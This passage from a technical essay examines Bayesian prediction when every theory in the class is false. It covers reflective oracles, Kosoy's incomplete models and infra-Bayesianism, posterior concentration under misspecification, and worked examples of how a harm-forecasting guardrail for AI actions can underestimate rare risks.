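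This construction does not quite refute Bengio and colleagues. If their hypothesis class contains every computable theory, the exact posterior P_n is not itself computable, so no machine can run it and do the opposite. But the trained network Q is a program, so the construction works against it. Realizability could therefore hold for P_n while Q, the system people actually use, made the same mistake forever. The construction proves that a bad world exists for each predictor, but not how often this would matter. Most of what people want forecast, such as the weather or the behaviour of a chemical, is not set up to contradict a forecasting program. Competitors and adversaries might try to contradict one, especially if many people had copies of it.

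One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* argues more broadly that ideal theories of reasoning usually start with a set of practical strategies and then recommend searching or averaging over all of them, which is not itself a practical strategy. For example, Solomonoff's average over computable predictors is not computable, and logical induction averages over fast procedures but is not fast. Any averaging that a real machine can do is already one of the strategies in the set, so the ideal describes only the further benefit of doing what no machine can do.

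Another commenter answers that nobody can search the whole game of chess, but searching a few moves ahead and then roughly judging the position works well. The first commenter replies that many different approximations approach the same ideal, and we cannot tell from the ideal which of them will be good when cut short. Series for π are an example. Ten terms of 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give about 3.04, while ten terms of some other series give dozens of correct decimal places. This reply seems right as a warning about approximations, but it goes too far if it means that we can learn nothing from ideals. Demski and Garrabrant defend studying models that no one could run. Their complaint about AIXI is that it defines good reasoning only for an agent much bigger than its environment.

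### Equally powerful reasoners

Adding a theory to the class changed the device that the theory was supposed to describe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same circularity in game theory, between two players who are each trying to learn how the other plays. Player 1 has a class of possible strategies for player 2, forms a weighted average of them and works out the best response. For player 2 to have a grain of truth, that best response must be in player 2's own class. If it is missing and player 2 adds it, player 2's average changes. Player 2's best response may then change too, and may no longer be in player 1's class. In that case player 1 has to add it, and the process starts again. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that already contains the best responses of players who reason with it.

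Demski and Garrabrant observe that the realizability assumption may be unrealistic in ordinary machine learning but is usually at least consistent. In games, the assumption may be inconsistent. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who both want to win cannot both predict each other better than chance.

AIXI fails for a related reason that arises from choosing actions, so it may not apply to a system that only predicts. Solomonoff's class consists of the distributions that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the right value but give no bound on the remaining error. Solomonoff's average over the class can be approximated in the same way, so it belongs to the class. AIXI falls outside the class because it has to choose the action with the highest expected reward, and rising estimates never settle which of two close values is larger. A world containing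 other AIXI agents is therefore outside the class that AIXI reasons with.

Whether a pure predictor's class contains the data therefore depends on what the other reasoners do. If another Solomonoff predictor generated the data by drawing each digit at random from its own probabilities, the resulting sequence would be within the class. If somebody compared those probabilities and chose an action accordingly, the sequence might not be. Even a completely passive predictor can face this problem if the world it is predicting contains powerful agents. Two forecasters who publish their forecasts can also have trouble, even if they have no goals. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither calculation ever ends.

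### Reflective oracles and their cost

An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Normally an oracle for one kind of machine cannot answer questions about machines that use it, so those questions need a stronger oracle, and so on without end. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this regress with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that have access to that same oracle. Given a machine, an input and a number p, it answers whether the machine's probability of printing a 1 is greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

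This exception prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than one half, then prints a 1 if the answer is no and a 0 if it is yes. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine never prints a 1, and if it always answers no, the machine always prints a 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine prints a 1 exactly half the time. This probability equals p, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

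The device that does the opposite of what is forecast also cannot make the predictor wrong if both have access to a reflective oracle and the device is in the predictor's class. The forecast must then settle at one half, where the device's next digit is a coin toss, so the forecast is correct.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem for agents like AIXI. Their class of possible worlds includes some with other agents that reason over the same class. They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses at each of the oracle's answers converge to the right one, though the program may never be able to tell that it has finished revising.

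Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. It has a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI, and its guesses improve over time, so one can stop the calculation at any point and use the current guess. They also consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation. If we stop the calculation after a fixed time, we have an ordinary computable predictor, and someone can build a device that does the opposite of what it predicts. Reflective oracles let equally powerful reasoners consistently predict one another, but they do not make the reasoners small enough to fit inside the world.

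In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues offer an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions only about the predictor itself, such as whether it gives a probability greater than p that the next digit is a 1. The predictor is a weighted average over machines that can consult this oracle. The definition is circular, since the oracle depends on the average, which depends on the machines, which depend on the oracle. They prove that a consistent solution exists, but don't know whether it is unique.

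This version removes an oddity of reflective oracles, which may assign arbitrary digits to machines that run forever without printing anything. But it requires every agent using the oracle to have the same prior, and it limits how many times an agent can consult the oracle for each action, so agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

Much of this still applies to a system that predicts but does not act. The proof that the inductor exists, and the theorem that its predictions converge to the truth in any world within its class, concern only prediction. The limit on planning no longer matters, but the shared prior still does, because separately built forecasters are unlikely to have one. Other results in the paper require agents that choose. For instance, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy may cooperate because it treats its choice as evidence about the copy's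 choice.

### When only some of the data are outside the class

In all these arguments, the whole class counts as failing if it lacks the true theory. Wyeth and Hutter ask what a predictor can still learn when part of its data comes from a process outside the class and the rest follows a simple rule. They consider a variant of AIXI that uses Solomonoff's distribution to predict its whole history, including its own actions. The process that generates those actions is outside its class, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

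The main theorems, adapted from earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, hold even without an agent. Take a sequence in which every second digit copies the one before it. A person would notice this quickly. But for some choice of the other digits, the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the correct copy keeps dropping below some fixed level less than one. Those other digits must form an uncomputable sequence, since otherwise the whole sequence would be in the predictor's hypothesis class.

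Dividing Solomonoff's probabilities for 0 and 1 by their sum fixes this. The two can add up to less than one, because some programs print the digits seen so far and then print nothing more. The division would turn 0.6 and 0.2, for example, into 0.75 and 0.25. The predictor's probability for the copied digits then converges to one, whatever the adversary does. The same holds for any digits that a program can calculate from the earlier ones, if a program can also tell which positions they occupy. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to digits that follow a rule only with some probability, but they leave the question open.

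They then apply both theorems to agents. In a world that returns each action, a 0 or a 1, to the agent as its reward, certain actions can make the uncorrected predictor fail. The corrected predictor learns any deterministic world that runs forever. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose the damaging actions by itself. A pure predictor chooses no actions, but the sequence theorems apply to it directly, since other people or machines can supply the unpredictable digits.

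Both versions of the predictor are uncomputable, so neither result is guaranteed to hold for a real machine. The results do show that a predictor can learn a rule that governs some of the data even when it has no true theory of all the data, and that a seemingly minor technical choice can decide whether it does. In Wyeth and Hutter's setting, the predictor still has to spread its weight over complete theories to learn that rule, whereas those who favour partial hypotheses would let it consider the rule alone.

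## The view that theories should be allowed to be partial

The copying rule that Wyeth and Hutter's corrected predictor learned was true, short and easy to compute, although no complete theory in the predictor's class was true. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has gone furthest in building a theory of learning around rules like this. In *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), she objects that realizability requires the world to be simpler than the reasoner observing it. She proposes dropping realizability and letting a hypothesis describe some features of the data while leaving the rest open, so that a predictor too small to hold a true complete theory may still hold several true partial ones.

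### Sets of distributions

Kosoy represents a partial hypothesis, which she calls an incomplete model, as a set of probability distributions over all possible data. The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. In one of her examples, a noisy sensor reports 0, 1 or 2. With probability 0.3, it ignores the process it is measuring and outputs one of the three digits at random. Each digit therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the process does. The set of all distributions with this property is a partial hypothesis that describes the sensor but assumes nothing about the process.

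An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. A reading of 2 on the sensor has a lower probability of 0.1 and an upper probability of 0.8. A complete theory is a set with one member, so its lower and upper probabilities are always equal.

The gap between 0.1 and 0.8 is an example of Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty where nobody has grounds for choosing a probability. A Bayesian would normally put a prior over the distributions in the set and average them. The average is a single distribution, so it is a complete theory and includes claims that the partial hypothesis did not.

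### When every second digit is a copy

Suppose a device prints digits in pairs, and the second digit always copies the first. Nobody knows a rule for the first digits, though about 90% of them turn out to be 1s. A Bayesian predictor has two complete theories with equal priors. Under the "coin" theory, each first digit is a fair coin toss and the second always copies it. Under the "lopsided" theory, each first digit has a 0.9 probability of being a 1, and the second has only a 0.8 probability of copying it.

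Both theories are false, but the coin theory contains the exact copying rule. Yet after 90 pairs of 1s and 10 pairs of 0s, the odds are about two million to one in favour of the lopsided theory, because its better predictions of the first digits outweigh its slightly worse predictions of the copies. After a hundred perfect copies, the predictor therefore gives the next copy a probability of only about 0.8. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes this kind of failure, in which a Bayesian with no hypothesis that matches the irregular digits may fail to learn the regular ones too.

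The partial hypothesis here is the set of all distributions in which the second digit of each pair is certain to equal the first. Before a pair begins, the lower probability that its first digit is a 1 is 0, and the upper probability is 1. If the first digit is a 1, the lower and upper probabilities that the second is a 1 are both 1. The lower and upper probabilities that the two digits will match are also both 1, even before either digit appears.

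The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what we would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy answered that any average takes us back to the Bayesian setting, which generally offers guarantees only for worlds that match something in the prior. Suppose the average treats the first digits as independent fair coin tosses. In 1,000 pairs, it gives a probability above 99% that between 450 and 550 of the first digits are 1s. If 900 of them are 1s, the average is a very bad theory, but the partial hypothesis is still true because it doesn't restrict how many are 1s.

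Using the copying rule to predict just the next digit takes little computation. Kosoy notes that, for this task, the example is a case of "sleeping experts", a machine learning setting where some forecasters abstain at some steps. A standard method treats an abstaining forecaster as if it agreed with the overall forecast, so abstaining never changes its weight. If the copying rule and the lopsided theory start with even odds, the first digits leave the odds unchanged and each copy multiplies them by 1.25 in favour of the rule, so they are about 87 to 1 after 20 copies.

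### Kosoy's forecasting theorem

Kosoy's 2017 theorem covers more general partial hypotheses, such as "the next number will be odd", which leaves open whether it will be 1 or 3. The theorem assumes a countable collection of such hypotheses, each a set of distributions, and a suitable way to update each set on the data so far. The true distribution must belong to at least one of these sets, but it can be any member, however complex, and an adversary may even choose it in response to the forecasts. The device that does the opposite of what a predictor forecasts could therefore produce the first digit of every pair without preventing the predictor from learning the copying rule.

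Under these assumptions, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every set in the collection that contains the true distribution. Many of these partial hypotheses can be true at once, whereas only one complete theory can be the true distribution.

The theorem uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric (the earth mover's distance) to measure how far the forecasts, which cover the whole future, are from a set. Kosoy rescales the metric as data arrive so that it keeps measuring differences in the near future. In the copying example, the probability that the pair k steps ahead will match tends to one for any fixed k. This guarantee is weaker than the classic Bayesian result, which uses total variation and so covers every future event at once, including the event that the copying never fails.

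The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Suppose the forecaster gives each copy a 0.8 probability of being correct. A gambler who trusts the copying rule can pay 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if the copy is correct, and gain 0.2 each time. Kosoy shows that the forecaster can set prices so that no gambler in a countable collection can make unlimited profits with bounded losses, so the ticket's price must approach 1. She adapted the method from logical induction. For each partial hypothesis, she constructs gamblers who would profit if the hypothesis were true and the forecasts stayed away from its set.

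The theorem does little to reduce the computation that prediction requires. A gambler's bet can depend on the current price, so the right prices are a fixed point, and the proof shows that one exists without giving a practical way to find it. The theorem also does not specify how long convergence takes. Kosoy explicitly leaves computational complexity aside. She notes that a forecaster is always more complex than each of the models it learns from, but these models can be much simpler than the world.

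### Can an ordinary predictor learn partial rules?

Kosoy's criticism of Bayesian learning does not apply to every hypothesis class. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proved the results about copied digits that Wyeth and Hutter later used. Its practical motivation was classification, where a system must predict each image's label without a theory of which images people will send. The rescaled version of Solomonoff's predictor learns any computable rule for the labels, even if the images follow no computable pattern. The proof covers only rules without exceptions and gives no rate of learning.

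*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) goes further for a predictor with access to a reflective oracle. The partial hypothesis gives a computable interval, which can depend on the digits so far, for the probability that the next digit is a 1. The predictor averages over complete theories and always reports a single probability. Kusum proves that if the hypothesis is true, the distance between that probability and the interval tends to zero with probability one. The result covers rules that hold only with some probability. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the ordinary rescaled predictor can also learn such rules, and Kusum's result does not settle that question.

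The proof uses a corrected copy of the predictor. If the hypothesis allows probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5 and the predictor outputs 0.6, the copy outputs 0.5. If the predictor's probability is already inside the interval, the copy leaves it unchanged. The reflective oracle ensures that this copy is one of the theories in the predictor's class, so the predictor's total log loss can exceed the copy's by only a limited amount. The true probability is inside the interval, so each correction reduces the expected log loss, and larger corrections reduce it more. The corrections must therefore shrink to zero.

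If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the interval's two ends, the expected sum of squared distances is at most ½(K + C) ln 2, where the constant C does not depend on the hypothesis. When K + C is 100, the limit is 34.7, the same as Solomonoff's limit for a true complete theory of 100 bits. A partial rule may need far fewer bits than a complete theory of the same world.

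So a Bayesian can learn partial rules without treating them as separate hypotheses, provided that its class includes corrected versions of its own predictor. A small class of complete theories usually lacks these, as the example of the device that prints pairs shows. The predictors in both papers are uncomputable. The case for adding partial hypotheses explicitly is therefore still strong for a machine that someone could build.

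### Choosing by the worst case

In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel extended partial hypotheses from forecasting to decisions and called the result infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they posted under the names Vanessa and Diffractor, assumes only that the world has some properties that are easy to compute. For each policy, an infra-Bayesian agent finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution its partial hypothesis allows. It then chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest, as if an adversary picked the distribution. If there is no adversary, the agent will usually do better than this guaranteed minimum.

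Appel and Kosoy found that sets of distributions alone were not enough, because an agent that updated them in the obvious way could abandon its best plan. In their example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It could be in either of two worlds and has no probabilities for them. In one, it gets 1 for saying how the coin landed and nothing otherwise. In the other, if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

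Before the toss, the plan of always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in the first world and 0.75 in the second. The plan of naming whichever side lands up has expected rewards of 1 and 0.25. The worst-case rule favors the first plan, whose worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.25. If the coin then lands heads, saying "heads" gives 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, while saying "tails" gives 0 and 1. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

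Infra-Bayesianism solves this by storing, with each distribution, the expected reward from outcomes that did not happen. In this example, that reward is 0.5 in the first world and 0.25 in the second, and including it makes "tails" the better choice again. A system that only predicts has no rewards to store, but a guardrail that uses its forecasts to make a series of decisions could have the same problem. Kosoy and Appel later used infra-Bayesianism to address how a reasoner locates itself in the world.

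### The 2026 experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. They first confirmed that when each set had only one member, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one on four simple problems.

In the next experiment, the agent chose between two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. At worst, it would earn 0.3 less per step than the better arm, while always choosing the first arm could earn 0.5 less. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues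 acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also have chosen the second arm.

A third experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. The agent already knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and it chose the best policy. This result has little bearing on a system that makes no choices.

In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the higher probability could also give a reward of −1,000. The published figures fit runs of 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of the −1,000 reward on each pull of that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent put no probability on the world being risky. The table compares its results with those of Bayesian agents that always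 chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward of the best policy for the true world minus the expected reward of the agent's policy.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
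| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the large losses of the Bayesian with the bad prior, but it did no better than the Bayesian with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. An agent would get a regret of 39.6 by choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

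The agent that did badly in this experiment gave the risky world a prior of 1%, so the true theory was in its class. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when the truth is missing from a Bayesian's class. In the risky world, the arm that pays more often has a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so a Bayesian that knows which arm this is should avoid it once the probability of a risky world is above about 4%. A somewhat more cautious prior might have prevented most of the damage.

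The experiments also measured rewards rather than forecast accuracy, and the experimenters supplied the sets. The experiments are therefore more informative about how a guardrail might use an interval than about whether a predictor can find a good one.

### What a predictor should report

Suppose a predictor's partial hypotheses imply that the probability of harm from a proposed action is between 0.001 and 0.2, and a guardrail blocks any action for which the reported probability is above 0.05. The guardrail will block the action if the predictor reports the upper probability and allow it if the predictor reports the lower one.

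If the interval is reduced to a single number, the guardrail's decision depends on the choice of prior. A uniform prior over the interval gives an average of about 0.10, so the guardrail blocks the action. A prior that is uniform on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.038, so the guardrail allows it. The evidence supports the interval but gives no reason to prefer either prior.

Always reporting the lower probability would make the verdict depend on how the question is worded. The lower probability that the action will cause harm is 0.001, but the lower probability that it will be harmless is 0.8, so the chance of harm could be as high as 0.2. Anyone who asks only about harm will get the reassuring answer of 0.001.

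Kusum's result does not remove the difficulty, because it guarantees that a single forecast will end up in or near the interval, but not where in the interval. The forecast could settle at 0.002 while the true probability is 0.19 and still have no error under the theorem. For a safety decision, the predictor should report both ends of the interval, and the guardrail should compare the upper end with its limit. Bengio and colleagues' cautious guardrail already does something similar by using the highest estimate of harm from any credible theory. But their network Q returns one number per question, so it would need an additional output.

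Even an interval can leave out useful information. Suppose two drugs work through the same poorly understood mechanism, and the second is always half as likely to cause harm as the first. Their intervals for the probability of harm might be 0.001 to 0.2 and 0.0005 to 0.1. Because these overlap, we can't tell from the intervals alone that the second drug is safer, although it is safer under every distribution in the set. A predictor should therefore answer comparative questions from the set itself.

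### How wide should the set be?

If no partial hypothesis bears on a question, the interval is 0 to 1. A guardrail that uses the upper probability will then block everything, including actions that prevent harm. Critics of worst-case reasoning similarly argue that you might have a stroke in the next few seconds whatever you plan to do, so considering the worst case doesn't help you choose a plan.

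Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent still has a prior over many partial hypotheses and considers the worst case only within each one. One hypothesis can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn from the data that this limit holds. Kosoy adds in an interview with AXRP that the agent gets at least the reward it was guaranteed if the true world is somewhere in the set.

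This is a good answer as long as a true and useful limit is among the hypotheses. That requirement is much weaker than having a complete true theory, but it is still a form of realizability. If the predictor relies on an interval of 0.001 to 0.2 and the true probability is 0.4, the guarantee fails. Widening the interval makes this failure less likely but also makes the answer less useful, and Kosoy's theorem doesn't specify how wide the interval should be.

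The choice of set also determines how much we can learn from data. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is known to be between 0.4 and 0.8. If that chance is fixed, we can treat each possible value as a separate hypothesis, and a few hundred tosses will narrow the range considerably. If it might change before every toss, a single set has to allow every value in the range each time, and no number of tosses will narrow it. This is why Aryal and colleagues' agent would keep choosing the second arm even if the first gave a reward more often for a long time. They defend this behaviour on the grounds that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its chance of giving a reward, but if there is no adversary, the agent ignores useful evidence.

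Nobody has yet shown that the general method works at scale. Aryal and colleagues' program handles a finite number of outcomes, small collections of hypotheses and problems in which the agent's actions do not change the state of the world. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. To save memory, it stores only the corner points of each set that could affect a decision. In general, a set that allows a separate interval for each of 50 probabilities has 2^50 corners, or about a quadrillion. A predictor of anything as complicated as a chemical plant would therefore need a more compact way to represent its uncertainty.

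## What a posterior does when every theory is false

The posterior probabilities in a Bayesian calculation add up to one even if every theory in the class is false, so the calculation doesn't automatically flag a poor class. The predictor may become almost certain of a false theory. How much that matters depends on what the predictor is used for. A two-line proof shows that its forecasts of ordinary data will be nearly as good as those of the best theory in the class. No similar guarantee applies to its confidence in particular theories or its estimates of events that are rare in the data.

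### A fair coin and two biased theories

Suppose a coin is fair but the class contains only two theories, with equal priors. The "heads" theory gives heads a probability of 2/3 on every toss, and the "tails" theory gives it 1/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads theory, and each tail halves them. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, moving up or down by ln 2 (about 0.69) with equal probability on each toss.

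After 10,000 tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a standard deviation of 100. A result of 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails is therefore unremarkable, yet it gives odds of 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1, in favour of the heads theory. The chance that the odds are within 100 to 1 in either direction is about 6%.

The two theories are equally wrong, so nothing about the coin justifies the preference. The preference is also temporary, because with probability one the walk returns to zero infinitely often. In the first 10,000 tosses, the lead changes about 40 times on average. Bengio and colleagues give a general version of this example in an appendix to their 2024 paper, to show why their convergence theorem needs a true theory. Each theory's posterior keeps coming arbitrarily close to zero and to one, so it never converges.

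The forecasts get worse as the data come in. Before the first toss, the predictor averages the two theories and forecasts exactly one half, which is correct. After 10,000 tosses, its forecast is within 0.002 of either 1/3 or 2/3 in about 94% of runs. The log loss of such a forecast is about 0.059 nats per toss higher than that of a forecast of one half (a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). The predictor is also badly calibrated, since heads come up half the time when it forecasts 2/3. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean both calibrated and unaffected by the consequences of an answer. In this example, an exact Bayesian posterior is unaffected by the consequences of its answers but is not calibrated.

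Biologists have met a similar problem with real data. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes Bayesian analyses that assign higher probability to an incorrect evolutionary tree as the data increase. This happens when the candidate trees are nearly equally correct or incorrect and the dataset is very large. One paper in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* issue it introduces reported better results with new priors on branch lengths.

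### Which false theory wins

One theory usually has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than the others, and therefore a lower expected log loss. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then by the law of large numbers its average advantage per observation over any particular rival converges to the difference between their divergences. Its odds against that rival then grow exponentially.

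The "closest" theory is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For the device that prints a 1 seven times in ten, the fair theory's probability of 0.5 and the biased theory's 0.9 are equally far from 0.7. But the KL divergence is 0.082 for the fair theory and 0.154 for the biased one, because the biased theory gives a 0 a probability of only 0.1. The posterior therefore concentrates on the fair theory, and the forecast tends to 0.5. With the original priors of 0.8 and 0.2, the forecast before any data was 0.58, which was closer to the truth. Equal weights would have given exactly 0.7, but Bayesian updating favors the best single theory, not the weights that give the best average.

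Robert Berk proved a general version of this concentration result in 1966. The posterior concentrates on the set of theories with the least KL divergence from the truth, provided the observations are independent draws from one distribution and some regularity conditions hold. Roughly, the theories' probabilities must vary continuously with their parameters, the expected log losses must be well defined, and theories at the far ends of the parameter range must not keep fitting well. The theorem allows several theories to tie for closest, in which case the posterior may keep shifting among them, as it does with the coin.

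Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) described the shape of the posterior for classes with finitely many parameters. They assume a single closest theory, a log likelihood that is smooth and properly curved around it, a prior density that is continuous and positive there, and enough information in the data to rule out distant theories at the usual rate. The posterior then approaches a bell curve centred on a good estimate of the closest theory, but the width of the curve is generally wrong. For example, suppose every theory in the class gives the measurements a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. The posterior for the mean will be half as wide as it should be, and a 95% credible interval will contain the true mean only about 67% of the time.

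These theorems are less general than people often assume. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that the strongest concentration theorems they know of need much stricter conditions than the corresponding theorems for a class that contains the truth. Infinite classes cause particular trouble. Each inferior theory may eventually fall behind the best one, but at any moment infinitely many have not yet done so, and one of them may be ahead by luck. Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 that this goes on forever in one artificial classification problem. The posterior always puts most of its weight on bad theories, although the leading one keeps changing.

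Bengio and colleagues remark that their theorem for independent data can be adapted to a class that lacks the true theory, by replacing the true theory with the set of theories closest to it. For a finite class, this follows from the law of large numbers. For an infinite class, Grünwald and Langford's example suggests that the adaptation needs further conditions. A predictor of the world at large also rarely gets independent observations from a fixed distribution, so even the correct versions of these results apply to it only loosely.

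### The guarantee that survives

The best defence of Bayesian prediction without a true theory reuses the first step in the proof of Solomonoff's bound. Let P(x) be the probability that some theory in the class gives to the whole string of data x, let w be its prior, and let m(x) be the predictor's own probability for x. Then

m(x) = w P(x) + (the other theories' contributions) ≥ w P(x),

−ln m(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w).

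So the predictor's total log loss never exceeds that of any theory in the class by more than ln(1/w). The two lines hold for every string, including one an adversary chose, and they don't assume independence or that P is true.

Demski and Garrabrant explain this by treating the theories as experts and the posterior as the predictor's trust in each. An expert who does better than the predictor gains trust, and the predictor would be copying that expert completely before its total loss exceeded the expert's by more than ln(1/w). They conclude that Solomonoff's prior can be read as a guarantee of doing almost as well as any computable predictor, whatever the world is like, and need not be read as an assumption that the world is computable. Compared with a predictor that takes 100 bits to state, the extra loss is at most about 69 nats in total.

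This is a strong result for weather forecasting, text prediction and other tasks where average performance matters and some theory in the class performs well. It is also the main reason to expect a Bayesian predictor with a rich class to be useful even if the class contains no correct model, contrary to Requirement 3.11.

However, the best theory in the class may be poor. After 10,000 tosses of the fair coin, the predictor's log loss is typically about 560 nats more than that of a forecaster who always predicts one half, but less than one nat more than that of the better of its own two theories. When the device that contradicts its predictor prints 0 forever, the fair theory loses ln 2 nats on every digit. The predictor is wrong every time, but its total loss is within 0.22 nats of the fair theory's total, so it satisfies the bound.

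Besides an oscillating posterior and poor calibration, Demski and Garrabrant list other failures that the bound does not rule out. The predictor's estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and so may its estimates of latent variables, which are quantities that never appear directly in the data. It may also get causal structure wrong.

Averages can go wrong because log loss gives little weight to rare events. Suppose a machine breaks down on one day in 10,000, each breakdown costs a million dollars, and a theory puts the daily probability of a breakdown at one in ten million. The theory underestimates the expected cost a thousandfold, at ten cents a day instead of $100, but this error adds only about 0.0006 nats a day to its expected log loss. The posterior would favor it over a theory that had the right breakdown rate but whose forecasts of the machine's temperature were worse by 0.001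 nats a day.

### A rare harm

The same arithmetic can make a guardrail fail. Suppose two false theories start with equal weight and disagree about how likely a proposed action is to cause a disaster. The mild theory gives a probability of one in a million, and the severe theory gives one in ten. The data so far do not include the action. The mild theory fits the ordinary data slightly better, by an average of 0.001 nats per observation, for reasons unrelated to the disaster.

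| Observations | Odds for the mild theory | Reported probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.0000055 |
| 20,000 | 485 million to 1 | 0.0000010 |

A guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 1% chance of harm would block this one at first and allow it after about 2,200 observations. If the severe theory was right about the action, the true risk is still 10%. The predictor's estimate of the disaster's probability has fallen by a factor of 9,000, although everything the predictor has learned is about ordinary data.

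Bayes' rule would correct the error quickly once a disaster appeared in the data. After 10,000 ordinary observations, the odds are 22,000 to 1 in favor of the mild theory. One disaster is 100,000 times more probable under the severe theory, so observing it would shift the odds to about 4.5 to 1 in favor of the severe theory, and the next estimate of harm would be about 0.08. Correcting the estimate after a disaster might be acceptable when people can survive and record the harm, such as a failed batch of a chemical, but it is too late when the harm is irreversible.

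Skill at ordinary prediction is often related to accuracy about harm, though the example assumes it isn't. A theory that gets chemistry right will tend to predict both a reaction's ordinary behaviour and its explosions, so better data about reactions should improve both forecasts. The danger is greatest when a hazard depends on a mechanism that doesn't affect ordinary data, and it is hard to know in advance which hazards do. When every theory is false, the theory that is closest to the truth on most of the data may not be the closest on the question someone asks.

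### When the right answer is in the class and loses

In these examples, no theory in the class gave the right forecasts of ordinary data. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments are more surprising, because the predictor had the right forecasts available and moved away from them.

Linear regression models a number as a weighted sum of other measurements, called covariates, plus random noise. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) describe the set-up most fully in the longer first version of the paper. The predictor averaged over models with 0 to 50 covariates, using a prior that favoured fewer. Every model assumed the noise was equally large everywhere. Only four covariates actually mattered, each with a weight of 0.1.

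In the "correct model" experiment, the noise had a variance of 1/40 at every point. In the "wrong model" experiment, a fair coin decided whether a point had noise with a variance of 1/20 or had covariates and an outcome that were all exactly zero, so the overall variance was still 1/40. The theory with the four right weights was in the class, was the closest in KL divergence, and made the best possible predictions of the outcome. Its only false assumption was that the noise was constant, and it predicted the outcome at the zero points exactly.

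Standard Bayes did very well when the models were correct, but when they were wrong it favoured models with more and more covariates as the data increased. Averaged over 30 runs, the running average of its squared error was about three times the best theory's 0.025 up to about the hundredth point. It also predicted smaller errors than it made, and it recovered only with far more data. In a similar test where the true curve was flat, Bayes did well if the experimenters removed the points at zero, which were about half of the data.

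Grünwald and van Ommen attribute this effect of the harmless points to the averaging of models. All the heavily weighted models predict nearly zero at the zero points, so a model with very little noise fits those points extremely well. Elsewhere their predictions differ, which gives the average a wide spread. The average therefore behaves like a model with small noise at zero and large noise everywhere else, which resembles the truth but can't be expressed by any single model in the class. Its log loss can be lower than that of the best single model, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. However, each model in the average may be bad, and the average is bad at predicting the outcome itself.

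So the log-loss guarantee held throughout. With continuous parameters, the allowance grows slowly with the data instead of staying fixed at ln(1/w). Here it is roughly 3 ln n plus a constant, or about 14 nats plus the constant at 100 points. The predictor met the guarantee but still gave poor estimates of the expected value, which is what people normally want from regression.

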